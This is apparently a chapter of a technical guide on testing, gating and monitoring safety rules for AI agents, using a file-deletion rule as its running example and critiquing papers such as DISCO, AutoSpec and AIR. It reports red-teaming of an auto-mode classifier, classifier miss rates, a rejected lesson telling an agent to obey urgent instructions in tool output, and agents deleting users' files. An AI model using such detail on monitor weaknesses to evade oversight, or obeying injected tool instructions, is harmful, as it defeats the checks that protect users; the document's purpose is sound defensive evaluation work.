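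A miss rate on cases found by searching has the same limitation. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the auto-mode classifier with synthetic cases built to find its weak points. After improvements, the classifier missed 7% of them. Anthropic warns against taking this as the miss rate in real use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

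An unsuccessful search can also be hard to interpret. Kaur's analysis compares the search's chance of succeeding against a bad system with its chance of succeeding against an acceptable one. If these are 90% and 10%, a search that finds nothing favours the system being acceptable by 9 to 1. If they are 90% and 85%, the ratio is only 1.5 to 1. Testers can estimate the first chance by running the same search on a rule with a known fault. The second is harder to estimate because it requires a rule they already know is acceptable.

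A random sample of the agent's commands can measure common kinds but not rare ones. In a random 1,000 of the 100,000 commands, about 20 would be near misses, which is enough to estimate their share at roughly 1% to 3%. But on average only one would be dangerous. To collect 59 dangerous commands this way, people would have to label about 59,000 commands.

Sampling the blocked and allowed commands separately helps. A random few hundred of the 1,271 blocked commands would give a good estimate of precision. The misses are much harder to estimate, because only 28 of the 98,729 allowed commands are dangerous. Even if reviewers checked 3,000 allowed commands at random and found nothing dangerous, 0.1% of all allowed commands could still be dangerous. That would mean nearly 100 missed commands, and the rule's recall could be as low as 42%.

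Importance sampling makes this search more efficient. Reviewers check the cases most likely to be failures at a higher rate than the rest, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. For example, if 5,000 of the allowed commands can delete, move or overwrite files and reviewers check a random 1,000 of them, each checked command represents five. Finding five dangerous commands would give an estimate of 25 among the 5,000. Reviewers should also sample the other allowed commands, in case their list of risky operations is incomplete. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies importance sampling to rare failures of AI agents.

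Another approach is to extrapolate from the test set, which is many orders of magnitude smaller than real use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then uses the riskiest queries to predict what will happen with many more queries. The forecasts were accurate for several behaviours, but they can depend on the test set, so test queries still need to resemble real ones.

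### Why the best of 200 candidates looks good

So far the team has tested one rule. A discovery program may propose hundreds, and some will do well by luck. Suppose the team scores 200 worthless rules on 30 cases each, and every rule has a 50% chance of being right about any case, independently of the others. There is an 80% chance that at least one rule gets 22 or more right (at least 73%). A single worthless rule, chosen in advance, would do that well less than 1% of the time. On 30 fresh cases, the top-scoring rule would get 15 right on average.

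A standard significance test doesn't solve this. It calculates a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this good if the rule does no better than chance (the *null hypothesis*). If 20 of the 200 rules are useful and the team accepts every rule with a p-value below 0.05, it will accept, on average, 9 of the 180 worthless rules, plus 16 of the useful ones if the test detects 80% of them. Nine of the 25 accepted rules, or 36%, are worthless, even though each worthless rule had only a 5% chance of passing.

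The false discovery rate is the expected share of accepted candidates that are false positives. The standard way to control it is the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure. With K candidates and a target rate α, the procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most α × k/K, and accepts the first k candidates.

BH's guarantee holds when the tests are independent or related in certain ways. But candidate rules often overlap, and a team usually scores them on the same cases. *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025) notes that, in the worst case, such dependence can inflate the false discovery rate by a factor of about log K, which is about three for 20 candidates.

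### E-values

*E-values* avoid this problem. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the money held by someone who starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the hypothesis is false.

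The likelihood ratio in the earlier near-miss example is an e-value. There, the testers multiplied by 0.95/0.40 each time the model handled a near miss correctly and by 0.05/0.60 each time it did not. If the model is following the keyword rule, these happen with probabilities 0.40 and 0.60, so the average multiplier is

0.40 × (0.95/0.40) + 0.60 × (0.05/0.60) = 0.95 + 0.05 = 1.

The ratio of about 76 from five successes is an e-value against the keyword rule. Testers can keep multiplying it by the ratio from each new, independent case and decide when to stop after seeing the results. This isn't generally valid with p-values.

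Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted BH to e-values. Their procedure, *eBH*, sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which

k-th largest e-value ≥ K / (k × α).

It then accepts the top k candidates. With 20 candidate rules and a target false discovery rate of 0.1, the threshold is 200/k.

| k | k-th largest e-value | Threshold, 200/k | Reached? |
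|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 310 | 200 | Yes |
| 2 | 150 | 100 | Yes |
| 3 | 76 | 66.7 | Yes |
| 4 | 48 | 50 | No |
| 5 | 42 | 40 | Yes |
| 6 | 12 | 33.3 | No |

The other 14 candidates all have e-values below 5, so the largest k that works is 5. The team accepts the top five candidates, including the fourth, although it fell short of its own threshold. If the fifth e-value had been 39, the team would have accepted only three.

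Every accepted candidate has an e-value e of at least K/(kα), so 1/k is at most αe/K. Each false discovery adds 1/k, and so at most αe/K, to the false share of the accepted list. Candidates whose null hypothesis is true have e-values with an expected value of at most 1, and there are at most K of them, so the expected false share is at most α. The e-values don't need to be independent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

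The guarantee covers the average over many such searches, so any single list of five could contain two bad rules or none. K must also count every candidate the program tested. If it had tried 200 rules and discarded 180 after seeing poor results, the thresholds would be 2,000/k, and the team would accept none of the five.

Wang and Ramdas acknowledge that methods based on p-values often detect more when their assumptions hold. Converting p-values to e-values also loses information. One valid conversion is 0.5/√p, which turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of only 5.

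### DISCO

Madras and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested eBH on language models that look for behaviour patterns in other models. The heuristic methods with false discovery rates of 0.4 to 0.95 used raw frequencies or a model's judgement to decide which patterns were real. To add eBH, the researchers used half of each method's queries to find patterns and the other half, all new queries, to test them. This brought the false discovery rate close to the target of 0.1 on average, though it stayed above that for some tasks. With the same total number of queries, the methods also made 36% fewer true discoveries on average.

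Part of the loss comes from having to fix K in advance. If a program allows for 20 hypotheses but tests only five, its first threshold is 200 when 50 would have been enough. It can't use the final count instead, because the proof above requires that K not depend on the e-values, and the final count may. For example, a program might try more hypotheses when the early ones have low e-values.

DISCO, Madras and colleagues' method, avoids this by restricting the information the program receives. In each round, a language model chooses a new or existing hypothesis, and the system tests it on a batch of new queries and multiplies its e-value by the result. The system stops testing a hypothesis once its e-value reaches 50 or it has been tested in three rounds. In the strictest version, the model that chooses hypotheses receives only the broad range each e-value falls in. When the queries run out,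 the system applies eBH using the number of hypotheses it actually tested and an adjusted target level.

| Average true discoveries per run | Text tasks | Image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Best heuristic method with eBH | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Similar method with K fixed in advance | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 6.9 |

DISCO's estimated false discovery rate was about 0.01 or less in both groups of tasks. But on a task where image models complete the missing half of a symmetrical picture, it averaged about one true discovery, slightly fewer than the best heuristic method with eBH.

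The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- The limits on each hypothesis, here an e-value of 50 and three rounds, are fixed before the search.
- The model that chooses hypotheses learns about earlier results only through the broad ranges.
- The p-values are valid, and their distribution under a true null hypothesis is known.
- Each of the target model's answers depends only on its own query, which holds for a model that doesn't change or remember earlier queries.

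The main version of the guarantee can also fail by chance. Madras and colleagues expect it to hold in about 97% of runs.

The researchers had no list of true patterns to check the discoveries against, so they tried to replicate each one with 100 new queries. They counted a pattern as a true discovery if the new test gave a p-value of 0.05 or less. For example, one heuristic method reported that an image model completed fewer than 90% of pictures correctly when a picture's pattern was intricate or its background wasn't white, but the model got 99 out of 100 new pictures of this kind right. DISCO's finding that the same model had trouble with vertical stacks of symbols did replicate, with only 70 out of 100 correct.

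The 0.05 cut-off can reject a real but small effect, so the researchers used all the p-values for their main estimate of the false discovery rate. When a pattern is false, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about half of the false patterns should have p-values above 0.5. Doubling the share of discoveries with p-values above 0.5 therefore estimates the share that are false.

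The replication used new queries, but the same discovery agent wrote them. If that agent always phrases requests in a certain way, a pattern could replicate 100 times and still disappear when someone else writes the queries. Madras and colleagues warn that a finding may not hold for prompts generated another way, and they leave that question to future work. This is another reason for a team testing a safety rule to have a different model or a person write the cases.

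Using DISCO for deletion rules would also take more work. A program can count the words in a model's answer, but someone has to decide whether a user wanted the deleted files. The team would need to choose the null hypothesis carefully. The original keyword rule would probably beat chance on ordinary commands, so rejecting "this rule does no better than chance" would show little. A more useful null hypothesis is that the rule catches no more than 90% of dangerous commands, with a separate one for false alarms.

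## Deciding whether to adopt, narrow or reject the rule

After testing, the team can adopt the rule, narrow and retest it, or reject it. A sound way to decide is to use a gate, a set of limits that the team chooses before testing. The rule must meet each limit separately. For a safety rule, the gate needs a minimum benefit, a maximum number of failures on disconfirming cases, and a maximum amount of damage to what already worked.

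The team measures the damage on *regression cases*, which are saved cases that the current system handles correctly and that the team reruns after every change. If the agent has often cleared a project's `dist` folder without harm, the command to clear it is a regression case for any new deletion rule.

### How one combined score hides a failure

Many evaluations combine precision and recall into a single number called F1. *RePolicy* (2026), a study of models that select and apply safety policies, writes it in terms of the four outcomes:

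F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

False positives and false negatives count equally in this formula, and true negatives don't appear. Suppose a team tests two versions of a deletion rule on 100 dangerous and 100 safe commands.

| Version | Dangerous commands blocked | Safe commands blocked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98 | 40 | 0.82 |
| Second | 72 | 3 | 0.82 |

A gate requiring an F1 of 0.8 would pass both versions, although the first blocks 40% of safe commands and the second lets through more than a quarter of dangerous ones. With separate limits of 5% on each error, both versions fail, and the team can see which repair each needs. By the logic Ma and colleagues use, the team should tighten the first and broaden the second.

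Accuracy can be even more misleading. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns that accuracy can stay high despite many missed risks when most records are safe. In the earlier log, where 20 of 1,000 commands were dangerous, a rule that never blocked anything would be 98% accurate.

Recall alone can also mislead, because it doesn't account for false alarms. In *StepShield* (2026), a guard that matched fixed patterns caught 86% of rogue agent behaviour but also flagged 78% of harmless behaviour. Only about 8% of the test cases were rogue, so 91% of the guard's alerts were false.

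One way to avoid both problems is to fix one error rate and compare the other. *ExpGuard* (2026), which tests guard models for finance, healthcare and law, reports how many unsafe items a model catches when it may wrongly block only 1% or 5% of safe ones. This works for classifiers that produce a score, because the team can move the cut-off, but not for a text pattern like `rm -rf`, which has no cut-off to move.

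### How the costs of errors set the limits

A rule is better than no rule if the losses it prevents outweigh the interruptions it causes:

dangerous commands caught × cost of a loss > false alarms × cost of a false alarm.

In the earlier estimate for 100,000 commands, the original keyword rule caught 72 dangerous commands and raised 1,199 false alarms. The rule is worth having if losing wanted files once harms the user more than about 17 false alarms would, which is probably true for a home folder. Even a poor rule can pass this test, so a team should also compare the rule with the best alternative.

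The same reasoning helps with exceptions. Blocking a kind of command pays off when the chance that it is dangerous exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a loss).

If a loss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule breaks even on commands that are dangerous 1 time in 51, or about 2% of the time. An exception for a kind of command that is dangerous less often than that would do more good than harm. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that the best balance between the two errors depends only on the ratio between the classes, after each class's frequency is multiplied by the harm of misclassifying it. If dangerous commands become ten times rarer and each loss becomes ten times as bad, the best balance hardly changes.

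Anthropic's figures for the early auto-mode classifier show the trade-off in a real system. A fast first stage flags actions, and a slower second stage rechecks only those.

| Setting | Safe actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

If 100 of every 100,000 actions are dangerous, using the first stage alone would stop about 10 more of them and raise about 8,100 more false alarms. That is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous action is worse than raising about 780 false alarms. The estimate is rough because the miss rates come from just 52 dangerous actions.

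The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens after the block. In auto mode, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task, so a false alarm leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user. If every block ended the session, the same 0.4% false-alarm rate would be a serious problem. Anthropic adds that whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative, because it is a big improvement for users who had switched off all permission checks but arguably worse for those who read every request carefully.

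Costs don't simply add up, though. The fiftieth false alarm of the day may lead the user to disable the rule, so the team needs a cap on false alarms whatever the calculation suggests. For the deletion rule, the gate might look like this. (The limits are invented.)

| Limit | Cases | The rule passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 93 dangerous commands from unseen incidents | It misses at most one |
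| Failures on disconfirming cases | 60 fresh near misses and 30 unsafe commands that almost qualify for an exception | It flags at most three near misses and allows none of the unsafe commands |
| Damage | 500 stored regression cases | It newly allows no dangerous command and newly blocks at most five safe ones |

### Falsification-gated self-evolution

*When Should Agents Remember?*, from November 2026, describes a gate called falsification-gated self-evolution, which has three limits of this kind. It decides which lessons an agent may store permanently after finishing a task. The lessons cover work such as booking flights and editing calendars, as well as safety. They carry the same risk as discovered safety rules because each one generalises from a single episode.

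First, a language model writes the lesson in four parts. The deletion rule fits the same format.

| Part | Flight-booking lesson | Deletion rule |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The user asks for a round trip and gives both places and both dates | The shell is about to run `rm` with the options `-r` and `-f` |
| Behaviour change | Choose "round trip" before searching and fill in both dates | Block the command |
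| Expected effect | The booking contains an outbound and a return flight | The files the user wants are still there |
| Verifier | A program that inspects the booking database | A program that compares the disk with a list of wanted files |

The system then applies the lesson temporarily and has the agent attempt the same test tasks, called probes, with and without it. Eight transfer probes test whether the lesson helps on tasks that fit the precondition but differ from the original episode. Sixteen regression probes are tasks that the agent already solves. Another sixteen, the falsification probes, come in four kinds and test whether the agent applies the lesson where it shouldn't.

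| Kind of falsification probe | What it looks for | Example for the deletion rule |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Overreaction at the edge of the precondition | `rm -r build`, which lacks the `-f` option |
| Precondition violation | Action when the precondition isn't met | `history \| grep "rm -rf"`, which lists past commands |
| Regression | Harm to a similar task that the agent already solves | `rm -rf dist` before a routine rebuild |
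| Decoy | A wrong response to a superficial resemblance | `./confirm -rf orders.csv`, which runs a program called `confirm` |

A falsification probe counts as a failure if the lesson lowers the agent's score or the expected effect doesn't occur. The system commits the lesson to memory if the lesson raises the average score on transfer probes by at least 3 points out of 100, fails at most 5% of falsification probes, and lowers the average score on regression probes by at most 1 point.

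If a lesson helps but fails too often, the system refines it once, provided a more precise precondition could separate its failures from its successes. The system rewrites the precondition, rebuilds the probes and applies the gate again. If the lesson still fails the gate, the system rejects it.

The system committed the flight-booking lesson, which failed none of its 16 falsification probes. Another lesson was to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request contained "reschedule". It failed three probes because it also applied to requests to add a second event, cancel one or change only a reminder. The refined version applies only when exactly one event matches and the user asks to change its time. It failed no probes, and its benefit fell only from 10.4 to 7.6 points. A third lesson was to obey urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request.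 It helped on several transfer probes, but the system rejected it because it failed five falsification probes and no simple precondition would have isolated the failures.

In one run, the system committed 104 of 380 candidate lessons and rejected another 101 that had passed the benefit limit. Those 101 failed 22.8% of their falsification probes on average, compared with 1.3% for the committed lessons. A gate that tested only for benefit would have stored nearly as many of these risky lessons as good ones.

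The paper also tested the system with one part removed at a time. Without falsification probes, the share of harmful updates (committed lessons that damage performance on held-out tasks) rose from 3.6% to 10.6%, while success on WebArena, a collection of web-browsing tasks, fell only from 39.8% to 37.4%. A team that tracked only task success could easily miss this near tripling in the share of harmful updates. With a limit of about eight probes, those aimed at the particular lesson exposed roughly twice as many bad lessons as random ones.

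Some systems have a language model read a revision instead of running it on cases. In *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026), a model compares the old and new versions of an agent's written instructions and scores two criteria separately, one of which is whether the new version keeps every useful rule. Separate limits are sensible, but reading a revision seems to be a weaker check than running it. *When Should Agents Remember?* replaced its executable verifiers with a language model's judgement, and harmful updates rose to 9.4%. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026), a study of agents that write their own skills, removing the replay of held-out tasks lowered success by 10 points, while removing the model's review of the text lowered it by 4.

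### How strict a gate with sixteen probes is

One failure in 16 falsification probes is a 6.25% failure rate, which exceeds the 5% limit, so a lesson can pass only with no failures. Even with no failures on 16 independent cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as 17%.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing all 16 probes |
|---|---|
| 1% | 85% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 17% | 5% |

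Lessons with twice the permitted failure rate would pass almost one time in five. Under these settings, the average for committed lessons would have to be zero, but the published average is 1.3%. Some lessons must have faced more probes, or the count must have worked differently, but the paper doesn't explain which.

The paper also proves a guarantee for a stricter gate, which requires an upper confidence bound on the failure rate, instead of the observed rate, to be below 5%. According to an appendix, the main gate uses the observed rate, so the guarantee doesn't cover the experiments. The stricter gate couldn't have passed anything with the default number of probes. At 95% confidence overall, split equally between the three limits, zero failures in 16 probes gives an upper bound of about 35%. To pass, a single lesson would need about 180 clean falsification probes and more than 1,100 regression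 probes with no damage. The measured drop in harmful updates is still good evidence that the simpler gate helps, but a team can't cite the theorem to justify trusting a safety rule that passed 16 probes.

The guarantee also requires fresh probes after a refinement. The published algorithm rebuilds the probe set by picking the probes that score highest for similarity and risk, so it can reuse the ones that prompted the refinement. The calendar lesson's second result may therefore be clean partly because the precondition was fitted to those same probes.

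### Counting what a new version breaks

A revised rule can improve the average score while breaking cases the old version handled well. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured this in agents that edit their own written instructions. The usual gate accepts any edit that raises the average score on a validation set. Across 20 combinations of model and benchmark, this gate let edits break as many as 45.6% of the items the agent had previously solved.

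Their alternative runs the old and new versions on the same items. A win is an item that only the new version solves, and a regression is one that only the old version solves. If each regression counts λ times as much as a win, the gate accepts an edit only when three conditions hold:

- wins > λ × regressions;
- chance alone would rarely produce so many wins among the changed items;
- regressions make up no more than a set share of the items that the old version solved.

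Otherwise the gate keeps the old version. With λ = 1, the second condition compares the result with coin flips. Luck would produce at least five wins in eight changed items 36% of the time, so the gate rejects a new version with five wins and three regressions. Luck would produce eight wins and no regressions only 0.4% of the time. If regressions count double, wins have to make up more than two thirds of the changed items, and the probability of getting eight wins and no regressions by luck rises to 3.9%.

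The regression rate fell in 19 of the 20 combinations and stayed the same in the other. Final scores rose in all 20, by 8.7 points on average, so refusing doubtful edits didn't stop the agents from improving. But Wang, Xia and colleagues acknowledge that they reuse the validation set for many edits, and the test limits errors only within each comparison. With enough edits, some worthless ones will pass by luck, as with the 200 worthless rules earlier. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) addresses this by giving each successive edit a smaller share of one total error budget.

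Giving every regression the same weight doesn't suit the deletion rule, because one regression may be a blocked clean-up and another may be a lost home folder. It is simpler to count the two kinds separately and allow none of the second, as in the gate above.

### Narrowing a rule and rescuing it

The original keyword rule fails the gate because it flagged 18 of 30 near misses and caught only 9 of 30 paraphrased unsafe cases. But it stops `rm -rf ~/`, and its false positives fall into a few groups that the team can describe, so revising it seems more sensible than rejecting it.

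One engineer might revise the rule by rewriting its condition: *block a command if the shell will run `rm` with the options `-r` and `-f`, unless every target is on the team's list of replaceable folders or the user named it in a deletion request*. Another might keep the original rule and add 18 exceptions, one for each command it wrongly blocked. Both versions pass all 30 near misses, but on 60 new ones, the rewritten rule blocks 2 and the rule with exceptions blocks 34 (these numbers are invented). The rule with exceptions still blocks a search for `rm -rf` in `install.sh`, for example, because the exception for that kind of search mentions only `deploy.sh`.

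Popper called the second kind of repair *ad hoc*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he allowed scientists to revise a theory after a failed prediction, but the revision had to lead to new predictions that could also fail. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed an unknown planet to save the theory. They could also predict where the planet would be, and observers found Neptune there. According to Votsis's *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters within*, Popper considered a hypothesis ad hoc if it had no testable content beyond what it was introduced to explain.

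An exception to a safety rule implies that every case it covers is safe, so a single unsafe case among them refutes it. An exception for any folder with "cache" in its name is broad, and `rm -rf ~/geocache-photos` refutes it. An exception for one exact command gives almost no information about which future commands are safe. An exception for "appropriate deletions" is worst because no case can refute it, which was also the problem with the earlier rule against risky deletions.

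Some philosophers doubt that the label "ad hoc" is useful. Hunt (2012), in *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses*, argues that it has no settled definition and that later data can turn an ad hoc hypothesis into a respectable one. *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions* proposes an easier definition to apply, calling a solution ad hoc if no explanation supports it or if it doesn't diagnose the problem. A team can use this definition by writing down why the cases under each exception are harmless. Fresh cases will show whether a revision works beyond the failures that prompted it, so the team doesn't have to settle the philosophical dispute.

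Programs that revise rules automatically can also make ad hoc repairs. *VEPA* (2026), which has a language model revise a guardrail's rules, tells the model to make the smallest suitable edit and to preserve the behaviour that stored examples depend on. The smallest edit that removes one false positive is often an exception for that case. *VEPA* limits this by forbidding conditions that use an event's raw text or identifier, and it lets the model split an overly broad rule into narrower ones.

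*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) studies the rules that security teams use to detect intrusions, and finds that exclusions added to silence false alarms accumulate and persist. It cites earlier research by Long and Evans on nine years of changes to two public rule collections. They found that people had revised the detection logic of 56% of the rules, and that about a third of the rules went back and forth between wider coverage and fewer false positives without settling.

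Limiting the size of the rule set may help. *GRASP* (2026), a system in which agents write and test their own skills, scored 8.6 points lower when the agent could only add entries, and 7.0 points lower when the collection had no size limit. A team could cap the number of exceptions and require people to merge or remove an old one before adding another.

The first engineer's version isn't ready to adopt either. It still misses deletions done from Python, so it would fail the benefit limit. The engineer can broaden it, or state that it covers only `rm` and leave Python to a second rule. The narrower claim is legitimate if the team makes it before the next test and records the gap. *LiSA* (2026), a guardrail that learns from users' corrections, makes a similar choice automatically. It applies broad policies only when enough evidence supports them, and uses narrow local rules where similar cases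 have conflicting labels.

Each test of a revision uses up a sealed batch of cases. If the rule fails again on the last batch and the team can't explain why, rejecting it is the better choice.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

Even if a rule is right, the code that enforces it can be wrong, so the code needs its own check before deployment. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, had language models write programs that guard agents. A model that judged the programs found security weaknesses in more than 20% of them on average. An independent auditing step reduced the share from 44.8% to 8.2% for programming tasks with one model.

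A rule's error rates can also change after adoption, even if nobody edits the rule. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag a prompt when its score reaches a threshold. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with an updated one. In 10 of the 18 main comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one other comparison, it fell by at least half, which made the classifier more permissive than intended.

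Checking the AUC would have missed all this, because the AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. The classifiers still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, but the scores had moved relative to the fixed threshold. Rerunning stored harmless prompts reveals the problem, and resetting the threshold on them brought the false positive rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase. The team should also rerun stored dangerous cases, because moving the threshold changes the miss rate. A fixed text pattern has no scores that can shift, but an updated agent may start deleting files in ways the pattern doesn't cover.

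Users complain about false alarms, but a miss goes unnoticed until someone discovers the loss it caused. A second classifier can search for misses, but *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which describes a guardrail in commercial use, warns that an attack missed by both classifiers remains undetected. The team therefore still needs people to check a sample of allowed commands.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tests a full maintenance loop for a safety classifier. An alarm signals that the traffic has changed, people label up to 300 cases for each attempted repair, and the repair must pass a test on a separate set of 300 labeled cases, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points on each measure. The loop repaired 79 of 100 simulated changes within four attempts. It also raised 14 false alarms in 90 runs on unchanged traffic, so an alarm alone is a reason to investigate, not to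 withdraw the rule.

In falsification-gated self-evolution, each lesson has a running violation score, which rises when the lesson is used and its expected effect does not occur. Older violations gradually count for less. When the score exceeds a limit, 10% by default, the system stops using the lesson but keeps its test record. If the latest use makes up 5% of the score, three violations in a row are enough to exceed that limit, raising the score from zero to about 14%. Without this monitoring, violations after adoption rose from 3.1% to 10.6%.

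Automatic removal is riskier for a safety rule than for other lessons, because the agent may go back to dangerous behaviour. Without a deletion rule, for example, it can delete home folders again. Until a replacement has passed the gate, it is safer for the agent to ask the user before running commands the old rule would have blocked.

When the team adopts the rule, it should write down the grounds for withdrawing it, including a live false alarm rate above the agreed limit and a missed dangerous command that the rule was explicitly supposed to catch. The rule also needs a new test if the policy changes, if the agent gains a tool that the trigger doesn't cover, or if someone finds errors in the answer key that would have changed the decision.

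Deleting the rule may not remove its effects. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, an agent learned a bad skill for resolving Git conflicts and then wrote two more skills based on it. After the researchers removed the original, the other two remained, and the agent kept failing four of seven related tasks. A team that withdraws the keyword rule should therefore also retest every rule derived from it.

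## Checking published evaluations against the procedure

In 2026, researchers published four systems that turn recorded failures into safety rules and then test the rules. AutoSpec and AgentGuard learn from logs of agents' work, AIR from incidents as they happen, and World2Rules from reports of dangerous encounters on airport runways. Checking each evaluation against the procedure means finding out which confirming cases, near misses and paraphrased unsafe cases the researchers used, what they kept apart when they split the data, how many cases they had, and which results would have counted against the rules.

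### How the rules are made

AutoSpec, by Ma and colleagues, repeatedly edits expert rules to fix their misclassifications of traces (records of an agent's steps). The rules combine predicates, which are yes/no tests such as "this step makes a network call" or "the robot is carrying liquid", and each domain has 16 to 24 of them. In each round, the program uses inductive logic programming, a technique for finding logical rules that fit a set of examples, to search for the smallest combination of predicates that holds for every missed unsafe trace and for no wrongly flagged safe one. It then turns those predicates into possible edits, scores each edited version on all the labelled traces and keeps the best one if it beats the current rules. The loop ends when no edit helps, F1 reaches a target or the rounds run out.

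Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that flags any network call. Nine of its false alarms come from package managers, programs that download software, so AutoSpec adds an exception for them. The rule also misses a script that steals credentials, because it reaches the network through a separate process. AutoSpec therefore adds a branch for traces that read credentials and contact an outside machine.

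Both edits fix real mistakes, but they also make new claims. The exception implies that network calls by package managers are safe. A script that installs an untrusted package would disprove this, and RedCode, the collection that supplied the unsafe code traces, contains such cases. *AIR*, which also uses RedCode, lists untrusted installation among its 25 kinds of risk. The new branch comes from a single missed trace.

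*World2Rules* also uses inductive logic programming, but it checks its rules against normal operations as well as violations. A language model converts accident and incident reports into simple facts, such as which aircraft is landing on which runway. A second model does the same for pictures of routine airport traffic. The program pairs each report with one routine scene, looks for rules that flag the violation but not the routine scene, and discards the pair if it finds none.

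The program then adds the surviving pairs one at a time and relearns the rules each time. It accepts a pair only if some set of rules gets every accepted example right. Otherwise it removes examples from the pair until the rest fit, or drops the pair. Finally, it deletes any rule that covers fewer than a fifth as many violations as the rule that covers the most. It produced 15 rules from 300 reports, one of which flags an aircraft crossing a runway while another is landing on it.

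The routine scenes prevent rules that are far too broad. A rule that flagged every aircraft on a runway would fit the accident reports, but ordinary traffic would refute it. The paper proves that the final rules flag none of the accepted routine examples. The proof doesn't cover the examples the program removed, some of which may have been accurate records of unusual events.

AgentGuard and AIR express their rules in plain language. Each AgentGuard rule specifies when it applies, what the agent must not do, any exception, what to do instead and at which stage of the work. AIR writes a guardrail after each incident and checks the agent's later plans against it.

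### Rules tested on the tasks that produced them

*AIR* tested its generated guardrails by having agents attempt the same risky tasks in three rounds. The first round had no guardrails, and the system wrote guardrails from the incidents that occurred. It applied these in the second round, then added to or refined them wherever an incident still occurred. The third round used the revised set.

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final number of guardrails |
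|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Household robot | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Computer use | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

By the third round, the guardrails were being tested on tasks whose failures had already shaped them, so these tasks are confirming cases. The drop shows that the guardrails stop known incidents from recurring.

The paper concludes that the guardrails generalise beyond individual tasks. This has some support, since nine guardrails dealt with 54 incidents in the code tasks and most must have covered several. But all those incidents were available when the system wrote or revised the guardrails. Writing guardrails from half the hazard categories and testing them on the other half would have shown whether they cover anything new. The test also counted only incidents, so a guardrail that blocked every plan would have got a perfect score.

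AutoSpec's main results seem to come from a stricter test. According to the paper, the program revised the rules on one part of the data, and the researchers scored them on a disjoint part. The data consisted of 291 traces, 191 from code-running agents and 100 from household robots. Ma and colleagues report an F1 of 0.98 for code and 0.93 for household tasks, compared with 0.70 and 0.49 for the expert rules that AutoSpec started from.

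The printed figures don't fit that description. The number of unsafe traces in a test follows from the recall and the number of misses:

unsafe traces = misses / (1 − recall).

The expert household rules had a recall of 0.327 and missed 35 unsafe traces, so the test contained 35/(1 − 0.327), or 52, unsafe traces. The household dataset has 100 traces, 52 of them unsafe. The test therefore included every unsafe trace in the dataset, and a separate training split would have had none for AutoSpec to learn from.

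The code results raise a different problem.

| Method | Recall | Misses | Unsafe code traces implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 0.974 | 1 | 38 |
| Language model as classifier | 0.684 | 12 | 38 |
| AutoSpec without logic learning | 0.316 | 26 | 38 |
| Random search for edits | 0.974 | 1 | 38 |
| AutoSpec | 1.000 | 0 | 48 |

The formula can't be used when recall is 1, so the last row is calculated from precision. AutoSpec had two false positives and a precision of 0.960, which requires 48 true positives. With 38 true positives, its precision would have been 0.950 and its F1 0.974. The score would hardly change, but the five rows can't all come from the same test set.

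Both headline F1 scores, 0.980 for code and 0.933 for household tasks, also equal AutoSpec's final in-sample scores to three decimals. In-sample scores measure rules on the traces they were learned from, and these came from a separate experiment on how quickly the program improves. The code scores match even though the code runs in the two experiments started from different rules. The household scores without logic learning differ, at 0.667 in the headline experiment and 0.758 in-sample.

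The headline scores are therefore weak evidence of how the rules perform on unseen cases. A third experiment gives better evidence. Ma and colleagues learned rules from a random 70% of the tasks in each dataset and scored them on the other 30%. The rules' F1 was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for household tasks.

### What the splits kept apart

Even the 70/30 test is fairly narrow. The unsafe code traces include up to four from each of RedCode's 25 risk categories, so after a random split, most test traces share a category with at least one trace in the learning part (97% of those from categories with four traces). *AIR* found RedCode tasks so similar within a category that a single rule was often enough for all of them. The 0.957 therefore suggests that AutoSpec's rules handle more examples of the risks they were drawn from. Testing them on new kinds of risk would require holding out whole categories.

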